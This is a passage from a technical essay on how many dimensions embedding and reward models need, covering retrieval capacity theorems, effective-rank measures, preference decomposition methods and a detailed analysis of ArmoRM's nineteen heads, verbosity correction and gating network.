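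Weller and colleagues then built LIMIT, a benchmark of 50,000 short documents about what people like and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples", each with two correct documents. The best embedding models struggled to get 20% of the correct documents into their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 documents, they still failed to get all the correct ones into the top 20, although 12 dimensions were enough when the vectors were optimised directly. Training an embedding model on similar examples barely helped.

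Two replies argued that geometry was not the obstacle. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, proved that 2k dimensions are enough to select any set of up to k items from a collection of any size, if each query can set its own threshold. With the threshold fixed at zero, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, traced this construction to a 1985 paper and added that 2k + 1 is also the minimum once there are at least 3k + 1 items.

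The proof is short. Give each item a different number t, and let its vector be (1, t, t², …, t²ᵏ). The dot product with a query vector is then a polynomial in t of degree 2k, whose coefficients are the query's coordinates. The query needs a polynomial that is positive at k chosen items and negative at all the others. Such a polynomial changes sign at most twice for each chosen item, and degree 2k allows for 2k changes. For example, to select items 3 and 7 out of ten, we can use

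P(t) = −(t − 2.5)(t − 3.5)(t − 6.5)(t − 7.5).

The function equals 3.9 at both chosen items and is negative at the other eight. Its five coefficients make up the query vector, and adding items 11 to 1,000,000 would not require a sixth coefficient.

Bangachev and colleagues repeated the optimisation of Weller and colleagues for pairs, using two training losses. With the loss that Weller and colleagues had used, the number of dimensions needed grew as before. With a sigmoid loss, which treats each combination of query and document as a separate yes-or-no question, the optimisation succeeded with close to the minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The cubic curve evidently describes the training method more than the capacity of the space. In the final version of their paper, Wang, Yin and colleagues also report that simple embedding baselines can overfit LIMIT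 and beat the published scores of the language models.

### The price in margin

The polynomial above is 3.9 at the chosen items but −427 at item 10, so the decisive scores are tiny compared with the rest. Bangachev and colleagues measure this with the margin. After scaling all vectors to length 1, an embedding has margin m if every relevant item scores at least m and every irrelevant item scores at most −m. An error smaller than m in an item's score can't change whether the item counts as relevant.

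When the polynomial construction is used to select any 2 of 100 items, its guaranteed margin is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is less than the rounding error of a 32-bit number near 1, so this five-dimensional solution is nearly as fragile as the interleaved digits. With enough dimensions, the margin for pairs can be at least 0.26. For larger selections of k items, the best possible margin is about 1/(2√k).

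In their main theorem, Bangachev and colleagues prove that selecting any k of n items with a margin close to the best requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), and that this many is enough. For pairs, going from a thousand items to a million only about doubles the number of dimensions needed. Comparing raw dimension counts is therefore rather uninformative, because the five-dimensional and logarithmic answers are both correct but allow different amounts of error.

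All of this depends on k being small. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of relevance tables for which single vectors need exponential size to rank all the relevant documents first. If each text gets several vectors, a polynomial number of coordinates is enough. Single-vector models also did poorly on the paper's benchmark, ANDOR, and fine-tuning improved them only marginally.

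### What carries over to reward models

These theorems and experiments are about embeddings in general, and none of the experiments tested a reward model. The algebra still applies because a linear head also takes a dot product, so we can treat each response as a query and each criterion as a document. If no response violates more than three criteria, seven dimensions are enough, in principle, for linear heads to flag exactly the violated ones, however many criteria there are.

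The assumption that few criteria are violated may not hold. If there are N yes-or-no criteria and every combination of passes and failures occurs, the capacity argument applies to signs as well as scores, because the heads need N dimensions to get every sign right. With three criteria and two dimensions, for example, each head divides the plane with a line. Three lines make at most seven regions, but there are eight combinations, so the heads cannot represent at least one of them.

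The proofs also assume that the vectors can be chosen freely. In a reward model, training can set the heads' weights directly, but the network has to compute the hidden state from the text. The failures on LIMIT show how much this constraint can matter, since models with thousands of dimensions failed at a task for which twelve are enough. A reward model could fail in the same way even if its hidden state has more dimensions than its criteria require.

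A reward is usually the sum of the criterion scores, so a score of −427 would far outweigh a score of 3.9 even if both had the correct sign. To prevent this, the model would have to turn each score into a yes or no before adding, which requires a nonlinear step after the heads.

### How many rankings can reweighting produce?

Suppose the scores for each criterion are correct, and a developer can only change how much each criterion counts. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) prove in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* that if each of n items has a fixed vector of d numbers, such as these scores, then weighting and adding those numbers can produce at most n²ᵈ different rankings of the items.

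Two responses tie when the weights satisfy one linear equation, so each pair of responses defines a flat boundary through the origin in the space of weights. Crossing a boundary swaps two responses, and between boundaries the ranking stays the same. The number of rankings is therefore the number of regions, which is at most

2 × Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(n(n − 1)/2 − 1, i),

where C(a, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of a. With four responses and two criteria, there are six boundaries and at most 12 regions, so at least half of the 24 possible rankings are out of reach.

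Nineteen criteria are much less restrictive. With up to 20 responses, suitable weights can produce every ranking, unless the responses' scores satisfy a special linear relation. With 100 responses, weights can produce at most about 10⁵¹ of the 10¹⁵⁸ possible rankings. The same limit applies to a gating network like ArmoRM's, which sets the weights from the prompt, because all responses to the same prompt get the same weights. It also applies to LoRe, the low-rank method for modelling different users, with K weights per user in place of d.

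Developers would normally want the weights to be positive, which rules out far more rankings. In the earlier example, four responses had correctness ratings of 5, 4, 2 and 1 and similar thoroughness ratings of 4, 5, 1 and 2. Positive weights can produce only two rankings of them, because the first two responses beat the last two on both criteria. With the unrelated thoroughness ratings of 4, 1, 5 and 2, positive weights can produce three. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (2018) applies the same geometry to tables of scored items and finds 11 reachable rankings in a two-attribute example.

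More rankings are possible if people prefer an ideal value to a maximum, as they may for length. Items then rank by their distance from an ideal point. *Ordering Candidates via Vantage Points* (2023) recounts that Good and Tideman found the exact maximum number of such rankings in 1977, for voters who rank political candidates by how close they are. Four items in two dimensions allow at most 18 rankings, compared with 12 for weighted sums.

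Standard accuracy measures may not reveal that a model cannot produce some rankings. In experiments on film and product recommendations, Ohsaka and Togashi found pairs of models with almost the same ranking quality, but in each pair the model with fewer dimensions recommended a much narrower range of items.

A ranking that no choice of weights can produce may matter even with only three responses. Suppose they score (5, 1), (1, 5) and (2.9, 2.9) for helpfulness and safety. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the better of the two lopsided responses always gets at least 3, so the balanced response never comes first. If the reward is instead the lower of the two scores, the balanced response comes first with 2.9, and the other two get 1 each.

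## Measuring how many dimensions are in use

Several formulas convert a list of eigenvalues into a count of the dimensions in use, and their results on the same data can differ by more than a factor of two.

### Four formulas

Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_N be the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, and let pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ be the share of the total variance along the i-th direction.

Suppose the criteria are correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with each of the others. The direction for their average has an eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, and the three directions for differences among them each have an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Their shares of the total variance are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The last column of the table adds the rare safety criterion from earlier, which has a variance of 0.0099.

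| Measure | Formula | Four criteria | With rare safety criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σpᵢ² | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ) | 1.80 | 1.83 |
| Stable rank | 1 / p₁ | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Components for 95% of variance | smallest k with p₁ + … + p_k ≥ 0.95 | 3 | 4 |

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the first three measures all equal k. Otherwise, the stable rank is the lowest of the three and the effective rank is the highest, because they weight small eigenvalues differently.

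The participation ratio squares the shares, so a direction with 5% of the variance adds only 0.0025 to a sum of 0.73. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares, and each 5% direction adds slightly more to that entropy than the 85% direction does (0.150 against 0.138). The stable rank depends only on the largest share, so it would still be 1.18 if the other 15% of the variance were spread over a thousand directions. The component count depends heavily on the threshold, since one component covers 85% of the variance but covering 96% takes all four.

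None of the measures properly detects the safety criterion. The component count rises from three to four only because the extra variance lowers the first three components' combined share to just below 95%. The fourth component represents another difference among the original criteria, and safety would be the fifth.

The names aren't standard either. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) computes effective rank from the singular values of the data, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. This shrinks the gap between large and small directions and raises the effective rank of the four criteria from 1.8 to 3.1, so a reported effective rank means little unless we know which formula produced it. The paper also treats a high effective rank as a sign of noisy features, whereas in a discussion of capacity it would be a sign of room for more criteria.

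### From correlations to a participation ratio

For standardised scores, which all have a variance of 1, the participation ratio depends only on how strongly the scores correlate. The eigenvalues of the n × n correlation matrix add up to n, and, as in the proof of Welch's bound, the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared entries. The n diagonal entries are 1, and the other n(n − 1) have some mean square m, so this sum is n + n(n − 1)m. The participation ratio is the square of the first sum divided by the second:

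n² / (n + n(n − 1)m) = n / (1 + (n − 1)m).

With n = 4 and m = 0.8² = 0.64, this gives 4/2.92 = 1.37 again.

By this formula, the participation ratio can't exceed 1/m. If all correlations are 0.5, then m is 0.25, nineteen criteria have a participation ratio of 3.5, and a million criteria would still have less than 4. Long lists of moderately correlated criteria will therefore always look low-dimensional by this measure, even though each criterion may vary partly on its own. This limitation is relevant to the correlations among ArmoRM's criteria, discussed later.

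### Weights, states, scores or differences

The formulas apply equally well to the heads' weights, the hidden states, the heads' scores, and the differences between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses. The four can give very different counts for the same model.

In a hypothetical reward model with a width of 100, four heads each read one coordinate. These coordinates hold the four criteria above, with correlations of 0.8. The other 96 coordinates encode the topic of the prompt. They are uncorrelated, each have a variance of 1, and are the same for all responses to a prompt.

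| What we measure | Participation ratio | Criteria per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Head weights | 4 | 1.0 |
| Hidden states | 92.9 | 0.04 |
| Head scores | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Differences between responses to the same prompt | 1.4 | 2.9 |

The heads have perpendicular weights, so they count as four directions. The hidden states vary mostly by topic, which no head measures. Subtracting one response's hidden state from another's cancels the topic and leaves only the correlated criteria. Someone could cite a ratio of 2.9 to argue that this model has too many criteria, or 0.04 to argue the opposite.

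Real reward models show similar discrepancies. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* took the Skywork reward model that Nadaf studied and fitted a new head to the pooled preferences in PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The new head's weights were almost perpendicular to the original head's (cosine 0.012), but the two heads' scores had a correlation of 0.63. By the formula above, the two heads have a participation ratio of 2.0 when measured by their weights and 1.4 when measured by their scores.

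Two heads can also point in nearly the same direction and have uncorrelated scores. This happens with weights (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) if the first input coordinate never changes and the other two vary independently.

The hidden states determine what any linear head could read, while the scores reflect how much the criteria overlap in practice. Finding that the scores use few dimensions therefore doesn't show that the hidden state is full.

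### Principal components of preferences

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* presents a method called Decomposed Reward Models, which starts from 550,000 pairs of responses labelled by people or by GPT models. For each pair, the method subtracts the hidden state of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. It then computes the principal components of these differences (the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix) and uses each one as the weights of a new head. A reward model of width 2,048 yields 2,048 heads without further training.

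The paper justifies this with a derivation in which Bradley–Terry training on differences that average zero leads to an eigenvector. The derivation fails because of a sign error. For a small score difference s, the factor 1 − σ(s) in the gradient, where σ is the logistic function, is about 1/2 − s/4. With the minus sign, the only solution is a head whose weights are all zero, which makes sense because differences that average zero favor no direction. That leaves only the method's results to support it.

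The main test used RPR, a benchmark of pairs in categories such as humour and scientific rigour. For each category, the researchers used five labelled pairs to weight the 100 components with the most variance. For comparison, they weighted 100 random heads in the same way.

| Heads | Accuracy, Gemma-2B model | Accuracy, Llama3-8B model |
|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 0.714 | 0.844 |
| 100 random heads, uniform weights | 0.848 | 0.823 |
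| 100 random heads, Gaussian weights | 0.771 | 0.875 |
| 100 principal components | 0.900 | 0.931 |

Principal components did best on both models, but on the smaller model, one set of random heads achieved almost three quarters as much improvement over the trained head. Random directions contain no information about preferences, so these heads could only have worked because the hidden state already held information that the trained head didn't use. The five labelled pairs also helped, and the trained head was trained without them. For these categories, the bottleneck seems to have been the single head and its training, rather than a lack of room in the hidden state.

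Accuracy stopped improving beyond about 100 heads. The researchers attribute this to most of the meaningful directions being among the first 100, which would put the number of useful directions at about a twentieth of the width. I would be cautious about this estimate because a handful of labeled pairs is too few to determine which of 2,000 heads deserve weight.

### Rewards and the policies they produce

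A reward affects a language model only through training, so it also matters how many of the reward's dimensions reach the trained policy. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) trained 20 copies of a small language model, each on a different reward computed by a simple rule, such as vocabulary diversity, formality or readability. For 2,400 responses from the original model, they recorded two tables with 20 columns each, one of rewards and one of log-ratios, which measure how much more likely a response is under each trained policy than under the original model.

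In theory, the two tables should contain the same information. If training maximises a reward r minus a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model π₀, the best policy π satisfies

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt.

Once each prompt's average is subtracted, every log-ratio would then be a multiple of its reward, and the standardised tables would have the same effective rank. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the log-ratios had only about half the effective rank of the rewards. They suggest that the original model may have only a few directions that are easy to amplify, or that different rewards may encourage some of the same behaviours.

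The size of the gap depends on which responses are used to measure it. For ten policies trained on ten different reward models, the gap narrowed to 6.09 for the log-ratios against 8.00 for the rewards when the researchers used the policies' own responses instead of the original model's. In a group of four, the log-ratios had the lower rank only on the original model's responses. However, a separate test on the group of ten also suggested that the policies had fewer dimensions. When one log-ratio was left out, the other nine explained a median of 88% of its variance, compared with 50% for the rewards.

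If this holds for larger models and longer training, some of the dimensions in a detailed reward may have little effect on the policy. Concluding that they are harmless would still be risky. Hamidieh and colleagues point out that a rare response that exploits the reward may be missing from the sample, in which case no average over the sample will reveal it.

### Removing correlations during training

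Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, turned a measure of this kind into a training method. Their "effective information efficiency" is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first measures how equally the standardised rewards count in the total. If developers add two raw rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10, it is 11² / (2 × 101) = 0.60. The second measures overlap, and for n rewards with a mean absolute correlation of a, it equals

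1 / (1 + (n − 1)a).

This is the participation ratio divided by n, except that it uses absolute correlations instead of squared ones. For the four criteria above it is 0.29, compared with 0.34 for the squared version.

The RDPO method first puts the rewards on a common scale that limits the influence of outliers. It then whitens them (makes them uncorrelated, with equal variance) and adds them up.

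Whitening does less than the efficiency measure suggests when there are only two rewards. If A₁ and A₂ have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the sum of the whitened rewards is

(A₁ + A₂) / √(1 + ρ).

This removes the measured overlap but ranks the responses exactly as A₁ + A₂ does, so the policy gets the same preferences on a different scale. In RDPO's training run, three of the four task types had two rewards, such as correctness and length for mathematics. If the first step had given the two rewards equal variance, whitening could do little more for those tasks than change the weight of each task type relative to the others.

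With three rewards, whitening can change the ranking. Suppose a reward model's score and a rubric score correlate at 0.8, and length is independent of both. The whitened sum weights the two correlated rewards at 0.75 each and length at 1, so quality that both scores measure counts for less than it would without whitening.

Bai and colleagues tested whitening and the new scaling, separately and together, on a small model. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, accuracy was 78.6% with GDPO, an earlier method that standardises each reward before adding them up. It was 81.3% with whitening alone, 81.7% with the new scaling alone, and 83.6% with both. But on a creative writing benchmark, the full method scored 21.5%, below GDPO's 24.0% and the model's 30.1% before training.

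On the much larger LongCat-Flash, RDPO scored 89.0% on creative writing, against 82.5% for GRPO, which adds the raw rewards. On IFEval it scored 90.4%, against 89.5% for GRPO, and results on mathematics and coding were mixed. The large run did not include GDPO or test whitening on its own, so it is evidence that the full method can work at scale, but not that removing correlations caused the gains.

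### How many dimensions separate people?

The same question arises for differences between people. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) models these differences with K reward functions that all users share, an idea borrowed from recommender systems. On PRISM, with about four training examples per person, it reported 71.0% accuracy for new users, compared with 61.0% for a single reward model shared by everyone.

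Those results are now in doubt. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* reports that LoRe's released code formatted preferred responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response by checking for brackets. After the researchers fixed this, accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the original reward model. The bug had also made all of LoRe's shared reward functions converge on the one direction that encoded the formatting, so anyone counting dimensions would have mistaken the formatting error for a very simple structure in human preferences.

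The paper's own method gives each user a shared set of weights plus a personal deviation. The researchers fitted it to 200 users from Community Alignment, another dataset of individual preferences, with a median of 225 pairs per user. Accuracy was about three percentage points higher than the original reward model's with either one dimension or twenty. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

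This null result could mean that the method can't detect individual preferences. To check, the researchers added artificial preferences to the PRISM hidden states, with two groups of users preferring opposite ends of one direction. Accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83, so the method can detect strong preferences of this form. It could still have missed preferences that are weaker or that the hidden states encode differently.

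*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) found a higher number, with diminishing returns beyond six shared reward functions. The eigenvalues of the table recording each user's choice on each pair of responses levelled off at the same point. But real PRISM users rarely judged the same responses, so language models playing those users supplied the overlapping judgments. The figure of six may therefore reflect how language models imitate people.

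Shenfeld and colleagues also tested 28 volunteers, who preferred personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. To show that the personalised responses suited the individual, rather than being better liked in general, the study would have needed to compare them with responses personalised for someone else.

K depends on whether weights can be negative. LoRe allows only positive weights, so it needs two dimensions to represent one group that likes formality and another that dislikes it, whereas one dimension is enough if negative weights are allowed. In an artificial dataset with such disagreements, one dimension with signed weights and two with positive weights gave almost the same accuracy (0.890 and 0.888), while one dimension with positive weights performed at chance.

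The number of people in the data also matters. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on the gap between a reward model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. The bound approaches zero only as the number of raters grows, and with a fixed number of raters it levels off above zero however many comparisons each one makes. For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest with one comparison per rater, but a single comparison gives very little information about that person's weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating each user's estimated weights as exact. Errors in those estimates can look like extra dimensions of disagreement.

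### Why a count can mislead

A direction with little variance can still carry a criterion accurately. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01 and noise of 0.0001, a head can multiply it by 100 and recover the criterion almost perfectly. In the experiments with Decomposed Reward Models, the best of the top 100 components for reasoning on the Gemma model was the 33rd, and the best for linguistic creativity on the Llama model was the 38th, with an accuracy of 0.98. Choosing the best of 100 heads on the test data inflates accuracy, but it doesn't explain a score of 0.98, since the best of 100 heads guessing at random would score only about 0.64 on 80 pairs. Probing benchmarks, such as the one in *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), avoid relying on variance by testing whether specific criteria can be read from a model's representations.

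The units of the hidden state are also arbitrary. If we multiply one coordinate by 10 and divide every head's weight on it by 10, all the scores stay the same. But two uncorrelated coordinates that had a participation ratio of 2 now have one of 1.02. We could rescale the hidden states in the same way to have equal variance in every direction that varies, which would make the participation ratio equal the rank without changing any reward. Standardising the criteria removes the arbitrary units of a rating scale, but it also gives a rare failure the same variance as the other criteria. In the example with four correlated criteria and a safety criterion, standardising raises the participation ratio from 1.38 to 1.97.

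Small samples make the count too low. Even if n coordinates are truly independent, their squared correlations in a sample of T responses average about 1/(T − 1). With n = 4,096, the formula then gives a participation ratio of about 97 from 100 responses, 800 from 1,000 and 2,900 from 10,000. This problem does not arise with twenty rewards measured on 2,400 responses, as in PoEM.

Noisy ratings have the opposite effect and can make criteria look more independent than they are. If random error from careless annotators doubles the variance of each of the four criteria, their correlations fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and their participation ratio rises from 1.4 to 2.7.

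### Telling correlated data from a shortage of dimensions

If the scores of four heads have a participation ratio of 1.4, there are three possible explanations. The responses may have been good or bad in all four respects at once, the heads may have learned to score overall quality because their training data never separated the criteria, or the network may have too few dimensions to represent the criteria separately. The eigenvalues look the same in all three cases, but an experiment could distinguish them.

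The experimenters would write 16 responses to each of several hundred prompts, one for every combination of high and low correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity. Human raters would check that each response had the intended qualities. Some combinations would be hard to write, and the experimenters might have to replace a criterion that can't vary independently of the others. The four criteria would be uncorrelated in the finished set, so accurate scores would have a participation ratio of 4.

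If a language model writes the responses, the experimenters should use more than one model. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* compared hidden-state directions for six concepts, using contrasting texts from two language models. The average cosine between the two directions for a concept was only 0.67, and for repetition it was −0.25, although both sets of texts looked correct.

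The first step is to score the new responses with the existing reward model. If the participation ratio rises from 1.4 to nearly 4, the original responses caused the correlations. If the ratio stays low, the next step is to freeze the network, fit four new linear heads on half of the prompts and test them on the other half. If the new heads succeed, that would mean the hidden state represented the criteria separately and the old heads failed to extract them. Before interpreting a failure, the experimenters should add an artificial signal of known strength to the hidden states and confirm that new heads can detect it.

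If the new heads fail, the experimenters can retrain the whole network on the balanced responses at the same width. An improvement would suggest that the original supervision was the problem. To test directly for a shortage of dimensions, they can insert a linear layer of width k between the network and the heads, and retrain with different values of k. Since the four criteria are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the scores must lose at least half of the variance when k is 2, a quarter when k is 3, and none when k is 4, by the Eckart–Young theorem. If the errors follow this pattern, the layer's width limits the scores. If the errors stay high when k is 4 or more, they have some other cause.

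## ArmoRM: nineteen criteria read from one hidden state

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM from an ordinary reward model with one output. They removed its head, froze the rest of the network, and fitted nineteen new linear heads to ratings of helpfulness, safety, code style and other criteria. A gating network then weights the nineteen scores according to the prompt.

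The main aim of ArmoRM was to make rewards easier to interpret. If developers can see that 60% of a response's score comes from its length, they can set that share to zero. ArmoRM is also useful evidence on whether a reward model's mistakes come from having too few dimensions or from how its head reads them, because the hidden states stayed the same while everything after them changed.

### Fitting the heads

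The frozen network belonged to FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a Bradley-Terry reward model described in *RLHF Workflow* (2024). Its developers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and trained it on preference pairs for one pass through the data. According to the configuration file from RLHFlow, the project that released ArmoRM, the hidden state has 4,096 coordinates. Each head takes a weighted sum of them:

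rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · h(x, y), for i = 1, …, 19.

The weights minimise the squared error

Σ (wᵢ · h(x, y) − ratingᵢ(x, y))²,

where the sum runs over every rating in the data. The published formula would also allow training to adjust the network, but Wang and colleagues trained only the heads. They saved the hidden states and solved for the weights by linear regression on an ordinary processor.

Wang and colleagues give an example in ArmoRM's model card, the page that describes the released model. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the response is a bare list of nine words. On scales from 0 to 4, the annotators rated it 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 2 for verbosity. ArmoRM predicted 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3. All five predictions are too low, but coherence is still the highest, and complexity and verbosity are the lowest.

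The ratings come from eight datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | safety |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
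| Prometheus | 200,000 | Prometheus score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | judge-LM score |
| Argilla-Math-Preferences | 2,400 | instruction following (same head as UltraFeedback's) |

The datasets use different scales, so Wang and colleagues converted all ratings to a range from 0 to 1, with safe responses at 1 and unsafe ones at 0. An example from HelpSteer has ratings for five of the nineteen criteria, and the regression skips the other fourteen. Rating all of the about 585,000 examples on every criterion would produce 11.1 million ratings, but the datasets contain only 1.9 million, or 17%.

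Because the network is frozen and the heads share no weights, the squared error splits into nineteen separate regressions. Adding more criteria would leave the existing heads unchanged. The criteria don't compete for dimensions during training, so the ratio of criteria to width doesn't affect any head's accuracy. A head can still fail if the hidden state lacks the information it needs or if there are too few ratings to train it. For example, the judge-LM head has 13,000 ratings for 4,096 weights, or about three per weight, while each UltraFeedback head has at least 58 per weight.

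### Near-duplicates

Helpfulness appears twice in the table, and HelpSteer's correctness is close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness. Wang and colleagues noticed this overlap but kept the criteria separate because different judges had rated them. HelpSteer used 200 annotators in the United States, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback under different instructions.

Complexity and instruction following also appear twice each, once for general responses and once for code. Four criteria (the overall score, the Prometheus score, overall quality and the judge-LM score) don't name a specific quality. If we merge all of these overlaps by name, the nineteen criteria become twelve.

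Whether to merge them depends on what the count is for. If human annotators and GPT-4 rate helpfulness by different standards, a reward model may need two directions to predict both sets of ratings. But the second direction would represent a difference between judges rather than another quality people want.

We can't use the ratings to measure how similar the near-duplicates are. Only 30 of the 171 pairs among the nineteen criteria have ratings from the same dataset. The two versions of helpfulness are not one of those pairs, so we can't calculate the correlation between their ratings. We could run both heads on the same responses and correlate their scores, or calculate a participation ratio for all nineteen. However, two heads could agree because they share the same errors, or disagree because they were trained on different kinds of prompt.

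Redundancy within a dataset is simpler. If UltraFeedback's overall score were always the average of its other four ratings, linear regression would give the overall head exactly the average of the other four heads' weights. The overall head would then add a criterion without increasing the rank of the scores.

### The verbosity correction

Most of the nineteen scores are strongly correlated with verbosity, so a weighted average of them would favour long responses. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score r_v from each score:

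rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_v.

They choose each λᵢ so that rᵢ′ is uncorrelated with r_v across responses in UltraFeedback. They use Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, but λᵢ is easier to calculate with Pearson correlation, where it equals the correlation between rᵢ and r_v times the standard deviation of rᵢ divided by that of r_v. Suppose helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.15, verbosity has one of 0.10, and their correlation is 0.6. Then λ is 0.6 × 0.15/0.10 = 0.9, and a response that scores 0.1 higher on verbosity has 0.09 more subtracted from its helpfulness score.

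This removes 36% of the variance in the helpfulness scores. A developer would want this if the judges simply liked long responses. But if longer responses scored higher because they answered more of the question, the correction removes credit they deserved. The correlation is 0.6 in both cases, so the method can't distinguish them. The correction also removes the correlation only on average across UltraFeedback, so longer responses could still have an advantage on other kinds of prompt.

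The formula makes no exception for verbosity itself. Applied to verbosity, it gives

r_v′ = (1 − λ_v) r_v.

Any nonzero multiple of r_v is perfectly correlated with r_v, positively or negatively. Only setting λ_v to 1 removes the correlation, and this makes the corrected verbosity score zero for every response. Under the paper's formula, at most eighteen of the nineteen criteria therefore affect the final reward directly. Verbosity affects it only through the amounts subtracted from the others. If those amounts are all positive, a higher verbosity score always counts against a response, even when the prompt asks for a long essay.

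The released code applies the correction as a 19 × 19 matrix whose values are stored with the model's weights, so the code alone doesn't show whether verbosity's own entry is zero. In the synonyms example, Wang and colleagues give verbosity a total coefficient of −0.109 after the gating and the correction. This is consistent with complete cancellation, but the total could also be negative if verbosity kept some positive weight and the penalties outweighed it. With this coefficient, one extra point of predicted verbosity on HelpSteer's scale, which is 0.2 on ArmoRM's internal scale, lowers the reward by about 0.02.

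### The gating network

A fixed weighted average would give safety the same importance in a question about explosives as in an algebra problem. ArmoRM instead calculates the weights from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. This hidden state is the same for every response to the prompt, because a token's vector never draws on later tokens. The gating network passes it through three layers of 1,024 units and produces nineteen weights g₁(x), …, g₁₉(x), which are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is

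R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) rᵢ′(x, y).

Wang and colleagues trained the gating network on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets, with the rest of the model frozen. They used the Bradley-Terry loss, but multiplied the difference between the two rewards by a scaling factor β, which started at 100 and changed during training. The factor is necessary because the scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. If two responses' scores differ by 0.05, the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one is only 51% without the factor, but 99% with β = 100.

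The gating network has about 6.3 million parameters, far more than the 77,824 in all nineteen heads combined. It is still small compared with a language model, and training it took less than ten minutes on one GPU.

The gating network was trained only to predict which response people prefer, so it need not use each head for what its name suggests. In the synonyms example, the largest coefficient is 0.199, for code complexity, although the prompt has nothing to do with code. The next largest positive coefficient is 0.079, for instruction following. The network can use the code complexity head on any prompt where that head's direction helps predict the preference. This is only one example, but it suggests caution in reading the coefficients as an explanation of the reward.

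### One direction for each prompt

Substituting the formulas for the heads and the correction into the formula for the reward gives

R(x, y) = u(x) · h(x, y), where u(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) (wᵢ − λᵢ w_v).

For any one prompt, u(x) is a fixed list of 4,096 numbers. ArmoRM therefore ranks all responses to that prompt along a single direction in the hidden state, as an ordinary reward model with one linear head does. Unlike the ordinary model, ArmoRM can use a different direction for a different prompt.

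Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, helpfulness and safety. Their weights are 0.2 and 0.8 for a question about explosives, and 0.9 and 0.1 for a poem request. If responses A and B to the explosives question have hidden states (0.9, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.7), B gets the higher reward, 0.66 to 0.42. If two responses to the poem request have the same hidden states, the one with A's hidden state gets the higher reward, 0.84 to 0.52. No single fixed direction could produce these four rewards.

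A standard reward model can learn to adapt to the prompt in the layers before its last one. ArmoRM's earlier layers were already frozen when the gating network was trained, so only the gating network could learn any new dependence on the prompt.

If verbosity cancels, the directions u(x) across all prompts are combinations of at most eighteen vectors. The number of heads therefore limits ArmoRM to using at most eighteen of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions, even if the hidden state accurately represented hundreds of criteria.

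The cancelled verbosity score also gives the gating network an unexpected option. Any weight it puts on verbosity multiplies zero, so the reward becomes

R = (1 − g_v) × (weighted average of the other eighteen corrected scores).

This shrinks the gaps between responses without changing their order. With β = 100, a gap of 0.04 corresponds to a 98% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. If half the weight goes to verbosity, the gap falls to 0.02 and the probability to 88%. The gating network could use this to make less confident predictions for prompts where people's preferences are hard to predict, in which case a large weight on verbosity would have nothing to do with response length.

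### The 2024 results

RewardBench, a benchmark by Lambert and colleagues, consists of pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. The overall score is a weighted average of accuracy in five categories. The last category, a collection of older test sets, has half the weight of each of the others.

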